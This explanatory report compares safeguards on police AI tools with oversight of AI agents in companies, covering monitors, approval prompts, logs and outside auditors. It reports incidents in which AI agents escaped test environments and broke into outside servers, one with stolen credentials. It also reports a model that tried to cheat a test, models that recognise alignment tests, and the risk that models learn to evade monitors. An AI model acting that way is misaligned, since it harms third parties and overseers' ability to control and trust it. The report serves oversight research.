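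An Axon product manager told police that the company discarded Draft One's drafts "by design," to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for them and their attorneys. Another Axon employee argued that nobody expects an officer using a word processor to save every draft. The comparison is partly fair, because courts have long accepted reports without seeing earlier versions. But an officer who writes every draft was there and can testify about them, whereas with Draft One, software writes the first account and the officer then decides whether to accept it. EFF argues that the software's draft and the officer's report should count as two records by two authors.

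### California's law and Axon's new setting

California's legislature was already considering a bill, SB 524, that would make police keep the first draft. EFF pointed out that Draft One could not comply with it. The bill became law on October 10, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025). Under California's *Penal Code section 13663*, which contains the new rules, police who use AI to write a report must:

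- name the AI program and state prominently that AI wrote all or part of the report
- have the officer sign to confirm that the facts are true and correct
- keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report
- keep a record of who used the AI and which recordings it used

California's law almost certainly prompted the feature for keeping drafts that Axon planned to release in December 2025. In its guide, Axon doesn't name California but says the feature supports new legislation requiring agencies to keep original drafts. Utah also passed a law on AI reports that year, but according to EFF, it requires only a disclaimer and a check by the officer. Departments in other states can now use Axon's feature too.

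Axon's setting for storing drafts is off by default. Axon says an agency should update its own rules before it starts storing them, which is reasonable for a department deciding how long to keep them. But with this default, drafts outside California will usually disappear unless someone decides to save them.

A department can also turn the feature on and still break California's law. One option deletes a draft when the department deletes the recording it was based on. If police keep reports longer than recordings, the draft will be deleted before the report. Axon's guide warns departments in this position not to use that option.

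Even a saved draft may not show where an error came from. The software uses the officer's typed or dictated notes in the draft, but Axon doesn't keep those notes. If a draft states that a suspect smelled of alcohol and nobody mentions this in the recording, the officer may have added it or the software may have invented it. The log records that the officer added something, but not what. California could fix this by requiring police to keep the notes with the draft.

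The law also applies only to software that drafts reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so it may not cover an officer who types a few facts into a general chatbot and pastes the answer into a report.

Axon has fixed another problem that EFF identified. Its 2026 guide describes a report that lists Draft One use across a whole department, so a supervisor no longer has to look up officers one by one.

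### Prosecutors and the vendor's other products

Prosecutors can limit AI-written reports without a new law, because police need prosecutors to bring charges. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police they would not accept narratives written with AI. Prosecutors in Santa Clara County, California, suggested that each report disclose the use of Axon's Draft One. Police in Campbell, in the same county, began using Draft One before Axon had finished the disclosure feature.

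King County's refusal gives prosecutors the power to stop the practice, but only if they know when police have used AI. If experienced supervisors can't recognize these reports, prosecutors probably can't either. They would have to rely on officers' honesty or ask for the software's logs.

The ACLU's *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Stanley, 2026) raises a different objection, that a company whose software writes police reports may also sell the equipment mentioned in them. Axon sells Tasers, drones, plate readers and body cameras. Motorola sells report-writing software, plate readers and face recognition. Either company could benefit if its software left out a plate reader search or described the use of its equipment favorably.

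Stanley doubts that any company is doing this yet, but one company has shown a similar motive. Vigilant, a plate reader company that Motorola later bought, told police in a training presentation that it recommended leaving plate readers out of reports where possible. Defense lawyers often first learn from a report that police used such a tool. The Texas sheriff's office that used Flock to search for a woman who had had an abortion also used Draft One to help write its report on the case, according to 404 Media's *Texas police used AI to write report about using Flock to search*.

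An outside evaluator could test for this kind of bias by comparing the recordings, first drafts and final reports from incidents in which officers used a Taser. If the drafts left out the Taser more often than other equally important facts, the software would need fixing, whether or not anyone at Axon had intended the bias. The test is possible only in departments that keep their drafts.

### Tools that act with less direction

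Draft One produces a draft only when an officer asks for one. Some newer police tools start when a call or alert comes in, or carry out several steps before a person sees the result. The table describes typical versions, though products differ.

| Tool | What it does unaided | What a person still decides | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time crime center | Puts cameras, plate alerts and emergency calls on one screen and flags possible matches | Whether to act on a match and what to tell officers | Studies in Chicago and Miami link centers to more solved cases, but without random assignment |
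| Drone sent to a call | Flies itself to an address | When to launch, what to film and whether to send a car | Mostly police figures on response times and on calls that needed no car |
| AI call-taking | Answers non-emergency calls, asks questions and writes a summary | How to handle emergencies and whom to send | Mostly figures from vendors and call centers |
| Case file agent | Searches reports, recordings and phone data, then summarizes what it finds | Which leads to follow and whether to check the originals | Mostly vendors' examples and police accounts |
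| Face matching on body cameras | Compares the faces of people near an officer with a watchlist | Whether to stop someone | A small pilot in Edmonton, Canada |

A real-time crime center can combine errors from different tools. If a gunshot alert is false and a nearby plate reader flags a car because of an outdated hot list, an analyst may mistake the two errors for signs of danger. Testing each tool separately would not show how often this happens, so an evaluation of the center needs to follow a sample of its alerts through to what officers found.

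Police in Chula Vista, California, have sent drones to emergency calls since 2018. A drone can often arrive before a patrol car and show that a man reported to have a gun is holding a phone, which could prevent a shooting. It can also film homes along the way. Police count the calls where a drone made a car unnecessary, but some of those calls might not have needed a car anyway. A department could measure the drones' effect by randomly choosing which suitable calls get one and comparing response times, use of force and arrests.

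The most dangerous mistake in AI call-taking is to treat an emergency as routine. To catch this, someone has to listen to a sample of the calls the software handled alone, because checking the calls it passed to a person won't reveal the mistake.

An agent that searches case files creates a similar difficulty. A detective can follow a link to check a message the software quotes, but has no link to a message it missed. That message might clear the suspect, and the defense may be entitled to it. Police could measure the risk by running the software on closed cases whose files people have already read in full.

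Edmonton's police tested face matching on Axon body cameras in December 2025, with a watchlist of about 7,000 people. Officers on the street received no alerts, and trained staff reviewed the matches later. This is a sensible way to begin because the force can count false matches before an officer stops anyone because of one. But the test doesn't show how officers would respond to live alerts, when automation bias could lead them to trust a poor match.

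### The match that never took place

Police can also introduce AI into their work without buying anything, as they did in Birmingham, England. In the fall of 2025, West Midlands Police were planning for a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The city's safety advisory group, a panel of officials and other organizations that advises on the safety of sports events, followed police advice and decided on October 16 to bar Maccabi's fans.

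After public criticism of the ban, the group met again on October 24, and police gave it a longer written report. The report said Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on November 9, 2023, but no such match had taken place. The claim came from Microsoft Copilot, a general AI assistant. Evidence the force later gave Parliament suggested that nobody had authorized its use.

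Several people who could have caught the false claim missed it. The account below draws on the chief inspector of police's *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), and the IOPC, which investigates police misconduct in England and Wales.

1. **The researcher:** The IOPC is investigating an allegation that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings.
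2. **The intelligence unit:** Some of the material never went through the force's intelligence staff, and the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the report.
3. **Senior officers:** The commander who planned the operation prepared the report, apparently with approval from the top of the force.
4. **The safety advisory group:** Its chair had asked for "robust" information, but the group did not challenge the police evidence enough, in the committee's view.
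5. **The police and crime commissioner:** This elected official, who oversees the force, reviewed police information about Maccabi's fans and raised no concerns about it in a letter to Parliament that November.
6. **Parliament:** On December 1 the committee asked the chief constable, Craig Guildford, about the match. He blamed "social media scraping" and denied that AI was the source. On January 6 he told the committee that the force did not use AI and that the claim came from a Google search.

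Guildford corrected this in a letter on January 12, 2026. The committee concluded that he had not misled it on purpose, because his staff had not told him about Copilot. But others in the force already knew, and he had five weeks after the first hearing to find out.

Most of these people trusted that someone earlier in the chain had checked the facts. Outsiders found the errors by going to other sources. When The Sunday Times asked Dutch police about the force's account of disorder at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam, the Dutch police disputed parts of it. Cooke's inspectors interviewed police staff separately, and one of them identified the West Ham match as "an AI hallucination," meaning that an AI had invented it and presented it as fact.

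The invented match first appeared in the report eight days after the original ban, so it did not cause that decision. However, a police letter to the group's chair on October 10 had already included other claims from an AI search. People also made some of the errors without AI. The report put the number of officers deployed in Amsterdam at 5,000, which Guildford later called a "professional assumption." Dutch police told inspectors it was 1,200.

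Cooke attributed the one-sided assessment partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits what one already believes. This helps explain why so many readers did not catch the false claims. A label showing that a statement came from Copilot might have prompted someone to look up the match, but the officers would also have had to be willing to check evidence that supported their plan.

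Guildford stepped down in January 2026, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure Over Maccabi Tel Aviv* (2026). In August the IOPC announced that it was investigating him, three officers and the staff member. It has not yet decided whether any of them should face disciplinary proceedings.

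## AI agents in organizations, 2025–2026: who oversees them now

AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with limited human direction. They can edit files, run programs or send messages before anyone has read their work, whereas a report drafted by Draft One affects nobody until an officer submits it. An organization that uses an agent therefore has to decide beforehand what the agent may do, and it needs a way to find out what the agent did.

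### How a company can control an agent

Suppose an online shop has an agent fix a bug that charges some customers twice.

The shop first sets permissions that limit what the agent can reach. The agent might get a copy of the billing code and some made-up customer accounts, but no password for the live payment system. Engineers call this closed-off workspace a sandbox. It works without anyone watching if someone has set it up correctly.

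The shop can also require approval prompts, which make the agent wait for a person's permission before certain steps, such as installing outside software or putting the repaired code into use. Prompts work best if they are rare. An engineer who gets 80 in a day and finds nothing wrong with the first 70 probably won't read the last ten carefully.

An activity log records the commands an agent ran and the files it changed. Like police search logs, it is of little use unless someone reads it, and an agent can produce far more entries in a day than a person can read.

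Companies use monitors, either software or people, to watch an agent's actions and flag some for review. A monitor might flag an agent that searched for the live payment password during a repair that didn't require it. Some monitors check an action before it takes effect and can block it. Others check the log later, which doesn't slow the agent down but can't recover refunds the agent has already sent to the wrong people.

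A flag then has to reach someone who can act on it, which is called escalation. Whenever the agent is running, the shop needs an engineer on call who can pause it, cancel its passwords and undo its changes. If something goes wrong, an incident review uses the logs to establish what the agent did, which control failed and whether the same thing has happened before.

Monitors tend to raise many false alarms because harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and ten are harmful. A monitor that flags 90 percent of harmful actions and 0.1 percent of harmless ones would raise about 1,009 flags a day, nine of them for harmful actions. The company could make the monitor less sensitive and miss more harmful actions, hire people to check every flag, or have a second AI system check the flags first.

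The best-documented examples of these controls come from AI developers. Several have published accounts of how they oversee agents inside their own companies, and some have let outsiders check.

### Finding four incidents in 481 million transcripts

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its AI model Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during tests of its hacking ability. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

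Anthropic had kept logs of these tests, but its first search of them was too narrow. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but missed some. In August, while collecting files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, staff found the missed transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and staff found it partly because an outsider was going to see the files.

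Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The second search was far more thorough, and no team of people could have read 9.2 million transcripts. But when Claude reviews Claude's behavior, it may overlook or excuse the same things as the model it is checking. People or a different company's model could read a random sample of the transcripts that Claude cleared, which would give some idea of how often this happens.

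Incident reviews also depend on who decides what went wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two problems with the model's behavior, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. According to a list of criticisms reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the company had earlier sent Congress a letter, which it later walked back, calling the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration." A company that blames the model as well as the configuration has to change how it trains the model, not just repair the sandbox.

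### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic also publishes reports on the risks from its models. Its August 2026 report covers the period up to July 15. In it, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment means an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

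Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on several claims. The company's models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all their behavior without anyone knowing. If some misalignment exists anyway, the company's controls may prevent a catastrophe. These include automated monitoring after the fact, reviews of code changes, sandboxes, and classifiers (programs that sort activity into allowed and forbidden) that can block an action. Anthropic is less confident in these controls for the worst case, and considers them only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown.

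METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well.

They were much more critical of the evidence, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

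METR's reason for agreeing may not hold for future models. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do enough damage, a more capable model needs a new assessment, and its safety will depend more on the safeguards.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report and did not examine the company's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

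The same risk report shows that a control can be missing from part of a company's work. The Next Web reported that classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. A test of the classifiers' accuracy would not have found this gap, because the problem was where Anthropic used them.

### More access, less to publish

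METR has since gained much better access. According to a Japanese news report by Akinai (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over METR's risk analysis. Anthropic also gave the METR staff company computers and a place to work.

METR published two more assessments on November 5. One, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dealt with the risk that AI systems take over so much AI research that development becomes hard to control. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is meant to alert the company before the danger becomes serious.

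The other assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

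That is a reasonable concern, since publishing a way to speed up AI research could be dangerous. But the redactions force outsiders to trust METR's judgment on the central question. METR reduced this problem by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where they are relying on trust. In October, METR had seen less but could publish its whole review.

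Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this role. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR has too few staff and close ties to the company, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such close ties to a client might have to refuse the audit.

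METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish a warning but cannot make Anthropic delay a model or change its monitoring. A bank supervisor, by contrast, has the backing of a regulator with legal powers.

### What OpenAI monitors

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has described its own monitoring in more detail. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out four automated layers followed by a human response:

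1. Activation probes look for warning signs in the model's internal calculations while it runs.
2. A second AI model reviews the agent's activity.
3. An investigative agent looks into it further.
4. An automated investigation follows.
5. People respond, ideally before an incident gets worse.

Layers of checks can make it practical to review all activity, because a quick check can cover everything and leave a small share for slower ones. But a harmful action that the first layer misses may never reach the others. To look for such misses, OpenAI tests the layered system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks and audits current activity inside the company. For models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.

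METR reported in October 2026 that outside researchers with deep access had found gaps in what OpenAI monitored, and that the company then widened its monitoring.

Monitoring can also affect the behavior it is meant to detect. If a developer trains a model to avoid whatever the monitor flags, the model may learn to stop the harmful behavior or to continue it in ways the monitor doesn't detect. Either way, there would be fewer flags, which would look like progress. OpenAI treats avoiding this problem as a separate part of its monitoring work.

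A related problem is that models increasingly recognize tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 percent of cases.

This makes good test results less reassuring, since nobody can be sure that the model would behave the same way at work, though it doesn't prove that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. Anthropic's August report had already listed the possibility that awareness of being tested was more common than the company believed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also discusses the problem and describes an approach that combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behavior. Monitoring real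 work shows how the model acts when its actions have real consequences, but it may find a problem only after the agent has caused harm.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who will explain how a company's systems work. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in the evaluator METR to investigate, and it published a detailed report in late August.

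In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides disagree about why (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but gave no further details.

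The three dismissed researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems could still be monitored, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

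The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to withhold sensitive information, even from an evaluator, and a researcher can break a rule while trying to help an investigation. But the dispute could weaken outside oversight either way. Employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, and the evaluator may not realize what is missing. Written rules on what staff may share, agreed with the evaluator before an investigation begins, would protect the company's secrets and the people answering questions.

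### Outside auditors by December 31

In the United States, six companies have promised to hire outside auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 that contained four commitments but no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they agreed to the deadlines below in December.

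| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether the company is complying |

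The commitments are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. The deadline for hiring an auditor also falls, awkwardly, a month before the deadline for putting in place the minimum standards it would check. The auditors could use that month to comment on the standards before they are final, which would be more useful than waiting to check the finished version.

An auditor's effectiveness depends on whether it can examine real logs as well as written policies, whether it can publish what it finds, and whether the company has to respond. These terms can differ greatly even between two reviews of the same company a few weeks apart, as Anthropic's dealings with METR show.

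Four of the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) already have some experience of outside assessment. They took part in a pilot, also voluntary, that examined the risk from agents used inside AI companies and is described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The new deadlines at least make a missed one easy to see, since the company will have no auditor on January 1.

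### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is trying a different approach, in which human review of an AI system loosens as the number of cases grows. On October 5, 2026, a pilot began that lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review described the rules in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026):

| Patients | What a physician does |
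|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the AI's decisions afterward |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to their skin. This limit may protect patients more than the review does, because it rules out the most dangerous drugs no matter how badly the AI performs. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications, but a renewal continues a treatment that a person has already chosen.

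With a fixed case count, everyone knows in advance when review will change, and a busy clinic can't quietly relax it early. But 100 patients are too few to detect rare mistakes. If the physician finds no errors among them, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 500 patients without an error, the limit falls to about 0.6 percent, which may be acceptable for an acne cream but would not be for a drug that can kill someone.

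The counts are also reliable only if the physician checks as carefully on the hundredth patient as on the first. Utah could test this by slipping a few deliberately wrong prescriptions into the first stage, where a missed one could be canceled before it reached a patient. After a major update to Nolla Health's AI, the pilot should return to the first stage, because the early reviews covered an older version.

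## Where the comparison between police tools and AI agents holds and fails

A finding from policing applies to AI agents only if its cause is also present when an organization uses agents. The table gives one police example for each safeguard and the main reason the safeguard failed.

| Safeguard | What happened | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Los Angeles could not tell whether PredPol reduced crime | It had no comparison group and poor records |
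| Approval | San Diego approved streetlights that police later used for investigations | The use changed after the vote |
| Human review | Several people accepted a wrong face match for Robert Williams | They relied on the same blurry video or on each other |
| Logs | Braselton's police chief searched for his ex-girlfriend for about 13 months | Nobody independent of him had the job of reading the log |
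| Audits | Los Angeles issued one audit report on plate readers, despite requiring regular audits | Nobody enforced the requirement |
| Vendor contracts | Outside agencies searched Mountain View's cameras without permission | The city relied on the vendor's settings and records |
| Withdrawal | Los Angeles kept PredPol for a year after a critical review | No stated result would have ended its use |

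### Evaluation and approval

An organization that adopts AI agents may, like a police department, lack a comparison group, but it can create one more easily. A software company can randomly assign similar tasks to people with and without agents, then compare the time they take and the errors they make. It also has plenty of tasks, whereas Philadelphia's police had too few crimes in each square for a convincing test.

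Without such a test, an organization may rely on impressions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which experienced programmers believed AI had sped them up, although they took 19 percent longer. Those tools dated from early 2025, and newer ones are much better. But the programmers made the same kind of mistake as the police officers who thought Draft One saved them time.

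Approval is harder to transfer, because a private company has no equivalent of a city council. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) proposes an approval process for government agencies, which at the local level would be modeled on surveillance laws. An agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it effectively. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the justification. Green found no existing policy that required agencies to test human oversight in advance.

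This would be an improvement, but San Francisco's late policies and thin reports show that someone also has to check what happens after approval. In a company, a security team could do both jobs if it doesn't report to the managers who want the agent.

Use drift is also likely with agents. Suppose a company approves an agent to answer customers' questions, and a manager later lets it issue refunds. The product and the bill may stay the same, but the agent can now lose the company money. Approval should therefore cover a specific list of permissions, and each addition should require a new approval.

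### Human review

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a computer, 14 emphasized officials' freedom to use their own judgment, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all of them depend on people being able to catch a computer's mistakes, although most research suggests people do this badly. They follow wrong advice and reject good advice, and training does not eliminate the problem. Explaining how an algorithm reached its answer can make people trust wrong answers more.

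Green also argues that human review shifts blame from the leaders who chose a system to the person who used it. After Williams's arrest, Detroit's police chief and the vendors blamed the investigators. A company could likewise blame an engineer for approving a harmful action, even if that engineer had to answer 80 prompts that day.

The evidence on agents supports Green's first argument. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 programmers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or opening a file, without looking closely. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for this, because a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the code.

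Knowing the risks did not seem to help. Seventy percent of the programmers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved actions this way, compared with 43 percent of the others. These percentages are rough because the sample was not representative and the programmers described their own habits, though they had little reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

Some approval prompts also give people too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about agents and files and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. Some users had turned off the prompts, and others saw a command without being told its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

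An automatic monitor doesn't solve this if a person makes the final decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant that attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task.

- People who decided on every action approved 40 percent of the seven.
- In another group, an AI model handled some actions itself and referred all seven to the person, who approved 46 percent.
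- People who first wrote their own standing rules blocked the fewest. Most of their rules told the assistant to ask, and when it asked, they usually agreed.

Some approvals were reasonable. Most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which they may well have wanted. But more than a third of those who decided on every action also let it read private messages. A company that plans to send suspicious actions to an employee should therefore test the employee's decisions as well as the monitor's accuracy.

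More recent work is more hopeful about human oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that it can work when it is deliberately set up as a job, with trained people, enough time and clear responsibilities. Some people would check individual actions, while others would look for patterns over weeks or enforce legal requirements. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. A programmer answering an agent's approval prompts has the power to stop it, but may not understand the command or may be too tired to think about it.

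This is a sensible answer to Green, but an organization would still have to test whether the design improves oversight. Asking people about larger decisions is one promising approach. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes but only 3 percent of its requests to take individual actions. People may reject more plans simply because a plan gives them more to disagree with, but plans are also easier to judge than a line of code.

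Organizations should also be careful about what they infer from approvals. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since someone who has approved the same action 50 times may just be tired of being asked.

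### What a log reviewer would find

Only 20 percent of the programmers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited agents' actions. But even a complete log can be of little use if the reviewer reads only a small part of it.

Suppose a company's agents take 20,000 logged actions a day, and 20 of them breach its policy. An employee reads 200 actions chosen at random. Each has a 99.9 percent chance of being within policy, so the chance of finding at least one breach is:

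1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18 percent

For a 95 percent chance, the employee would have to read about 3,000 actions. At a minute each, that would take 50 hours for one day's log and turn up, on average, only about three of the 20 breaches. A small daily sample can still reveal a lasting problem. If breaches continue at the same rate, an employee who reads 200 actions a day will have read 3,000 after 15 days. But this is too slow if one breach can do serious damage.

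Now suppose that in all 20 breaches, one agent opened the same employee's salary record. A sample of 200 actions has less than a 2 percent chance of including two or more of these breaches, and a single one may look like ordinary work. Software can check all 20,000 actions and count how often each agent opened each record. If agents normally open a salary record once or twice a day, an agent that opens one 20 times will stand out. Flock's automatic scans look for repeated searches of one plate for the same reason.

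Grouping won't catch an agent that opens 20 different records once each. It can also raise false alarms, as it did in Surprise, Arizona, where a browser bookmark made an officer's searches look repetitive.

Vague reasons weaken both methods. If the log lists "maintenance" as the reason for every visit, a reviewer can't tell a breach from a repair, just as police auditors could learn nothing from "inv." A reviewer who recognizes only half of the breaches they read has about a 10 percent chance of catching one in a sample of 200 actions, and would need to read about 6,000 for a 95 percent chance. Grouping would still pick out the record with 20 visits, but the reviewer couldn't tell whether those visits were misuse or a long repair.

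Companies can record the reason for each search more easily than police can. An officer has to type a reason, but software can automatically attach an AI agent's assigned task to each log entry. A reviewer can then check whether the agent needed the records it opened for that task, for example whether it needed a salary record to fix a website.

### Outside audits

A company's own audit policy could go unenforced, as the one in Los Angeles did. Even when an audit takes place, its findings can depend on the auditor's ties to the company. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) draws lessons for AI audits from fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. In a two-year randomized trial, environmental auditors were more accurate when a common fund paid them than when the firm they were checking did. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors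 were more lenient toward places they had inspected before.

Six companies promised the White House they would hire their own auditors, the arrangement that did worse in the trial. Raji and colleagues suggest that a regulator or accreditation body could choose the auditors, or a central fund could pay them. They also propose a board to oversee auditors and a register of audit results, with confidential details removed.

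Independence also has drawbacks. An auditor who stays with a company for years learns how its systems work, and studies of rules requiring auditors to rotate have had mixed results. METR's staff inside Anthropic may notice problems that a newcomer would miss, but familiarity could also make them more forgiving.

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is selective and comes from very different fields. An inspector can measure a factory's emissions against a legal limit, but there is no comparable limit on how often an agent may exceed its instructions. An independent reviewer also can't make up for missing records, as the Los Angeles review of PredPol showed.

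Complaints can help auditors decide where to look. In one study, complaints about nursing homes predicted the homes' later inspection results. But people can complain only about harm they notice. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund may not know that an AI agent made the decision, just as some drivers didn't know police were tracking them.

### Contracts and withdrawal

A company that rents an agent depends on its vendor much as cities depended on Flock. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default setting of Claude Code, its coding agent, for several types of subscription. By default, a classifier now checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous, instead of the program asking the user to approve them. Anthropic announced the change, left existing choices in place and let administrators turn the feature off, which made this very different from the hidden setting in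 Mountain View. But for customers who had never chosen a setting, the vendor decided how the agent would be checked.

Customers can reduce this dependence by keeping their own settings fixed and requiring notice of changes in the contract. They may also find it easier to leave a vendor. Ninety-one percent of the programmers Wu and colleagues surveyed used at least two agents, and switching software is usually simpler than replacing cameras on poles.

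Private companies will often face less outside pressure to withdraw a system. Redden and colleagues found that when a government body's critical review helped end a system, there had almost always been critical press coverage too. But journalists can't use public records laws to get a private company's agent logs.

A company that pays for an agent has a stronger reason to drop one that doesn't work than a police department has to drop a tool it got through a grant or a free trial. But the company has less reason to drop an agent that saves it money but harms other people. It should therefore decide in advance what harm would make it stop using the agent, and who outside the team using it can order that.

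### Differences that weaken the comparison

People cause most misuse of police tools, but an AI agent can cause harm that nobody asked for. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a hacking test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's test systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

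Criminal penalties may deter an officer from stalking someone, but they can't deter a model in the same way. Developers can instead retrain the model or limit its permissions, and they can apply the fix to every copy. But because copies can also share a fault, thousands of customers may have the same problem at once. An agent with enough access might also change its own log, so the log should be kept where the agent can't edit it.

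An AI agent could run as many searches in minutes as Braselton's police chief ran in 13 months, which makes a late audit less useful. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides AI oversight into audits before use, monitoring during use and investigations after an incident. Police have relied mostly on approval beforehand and investigation afterward. Agents that can do serious damage quickly also need monitoring that can stop an action before it takes effect.

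Software makes this possible because it can check every action, but someone must still review a sample of the actions it allowed.

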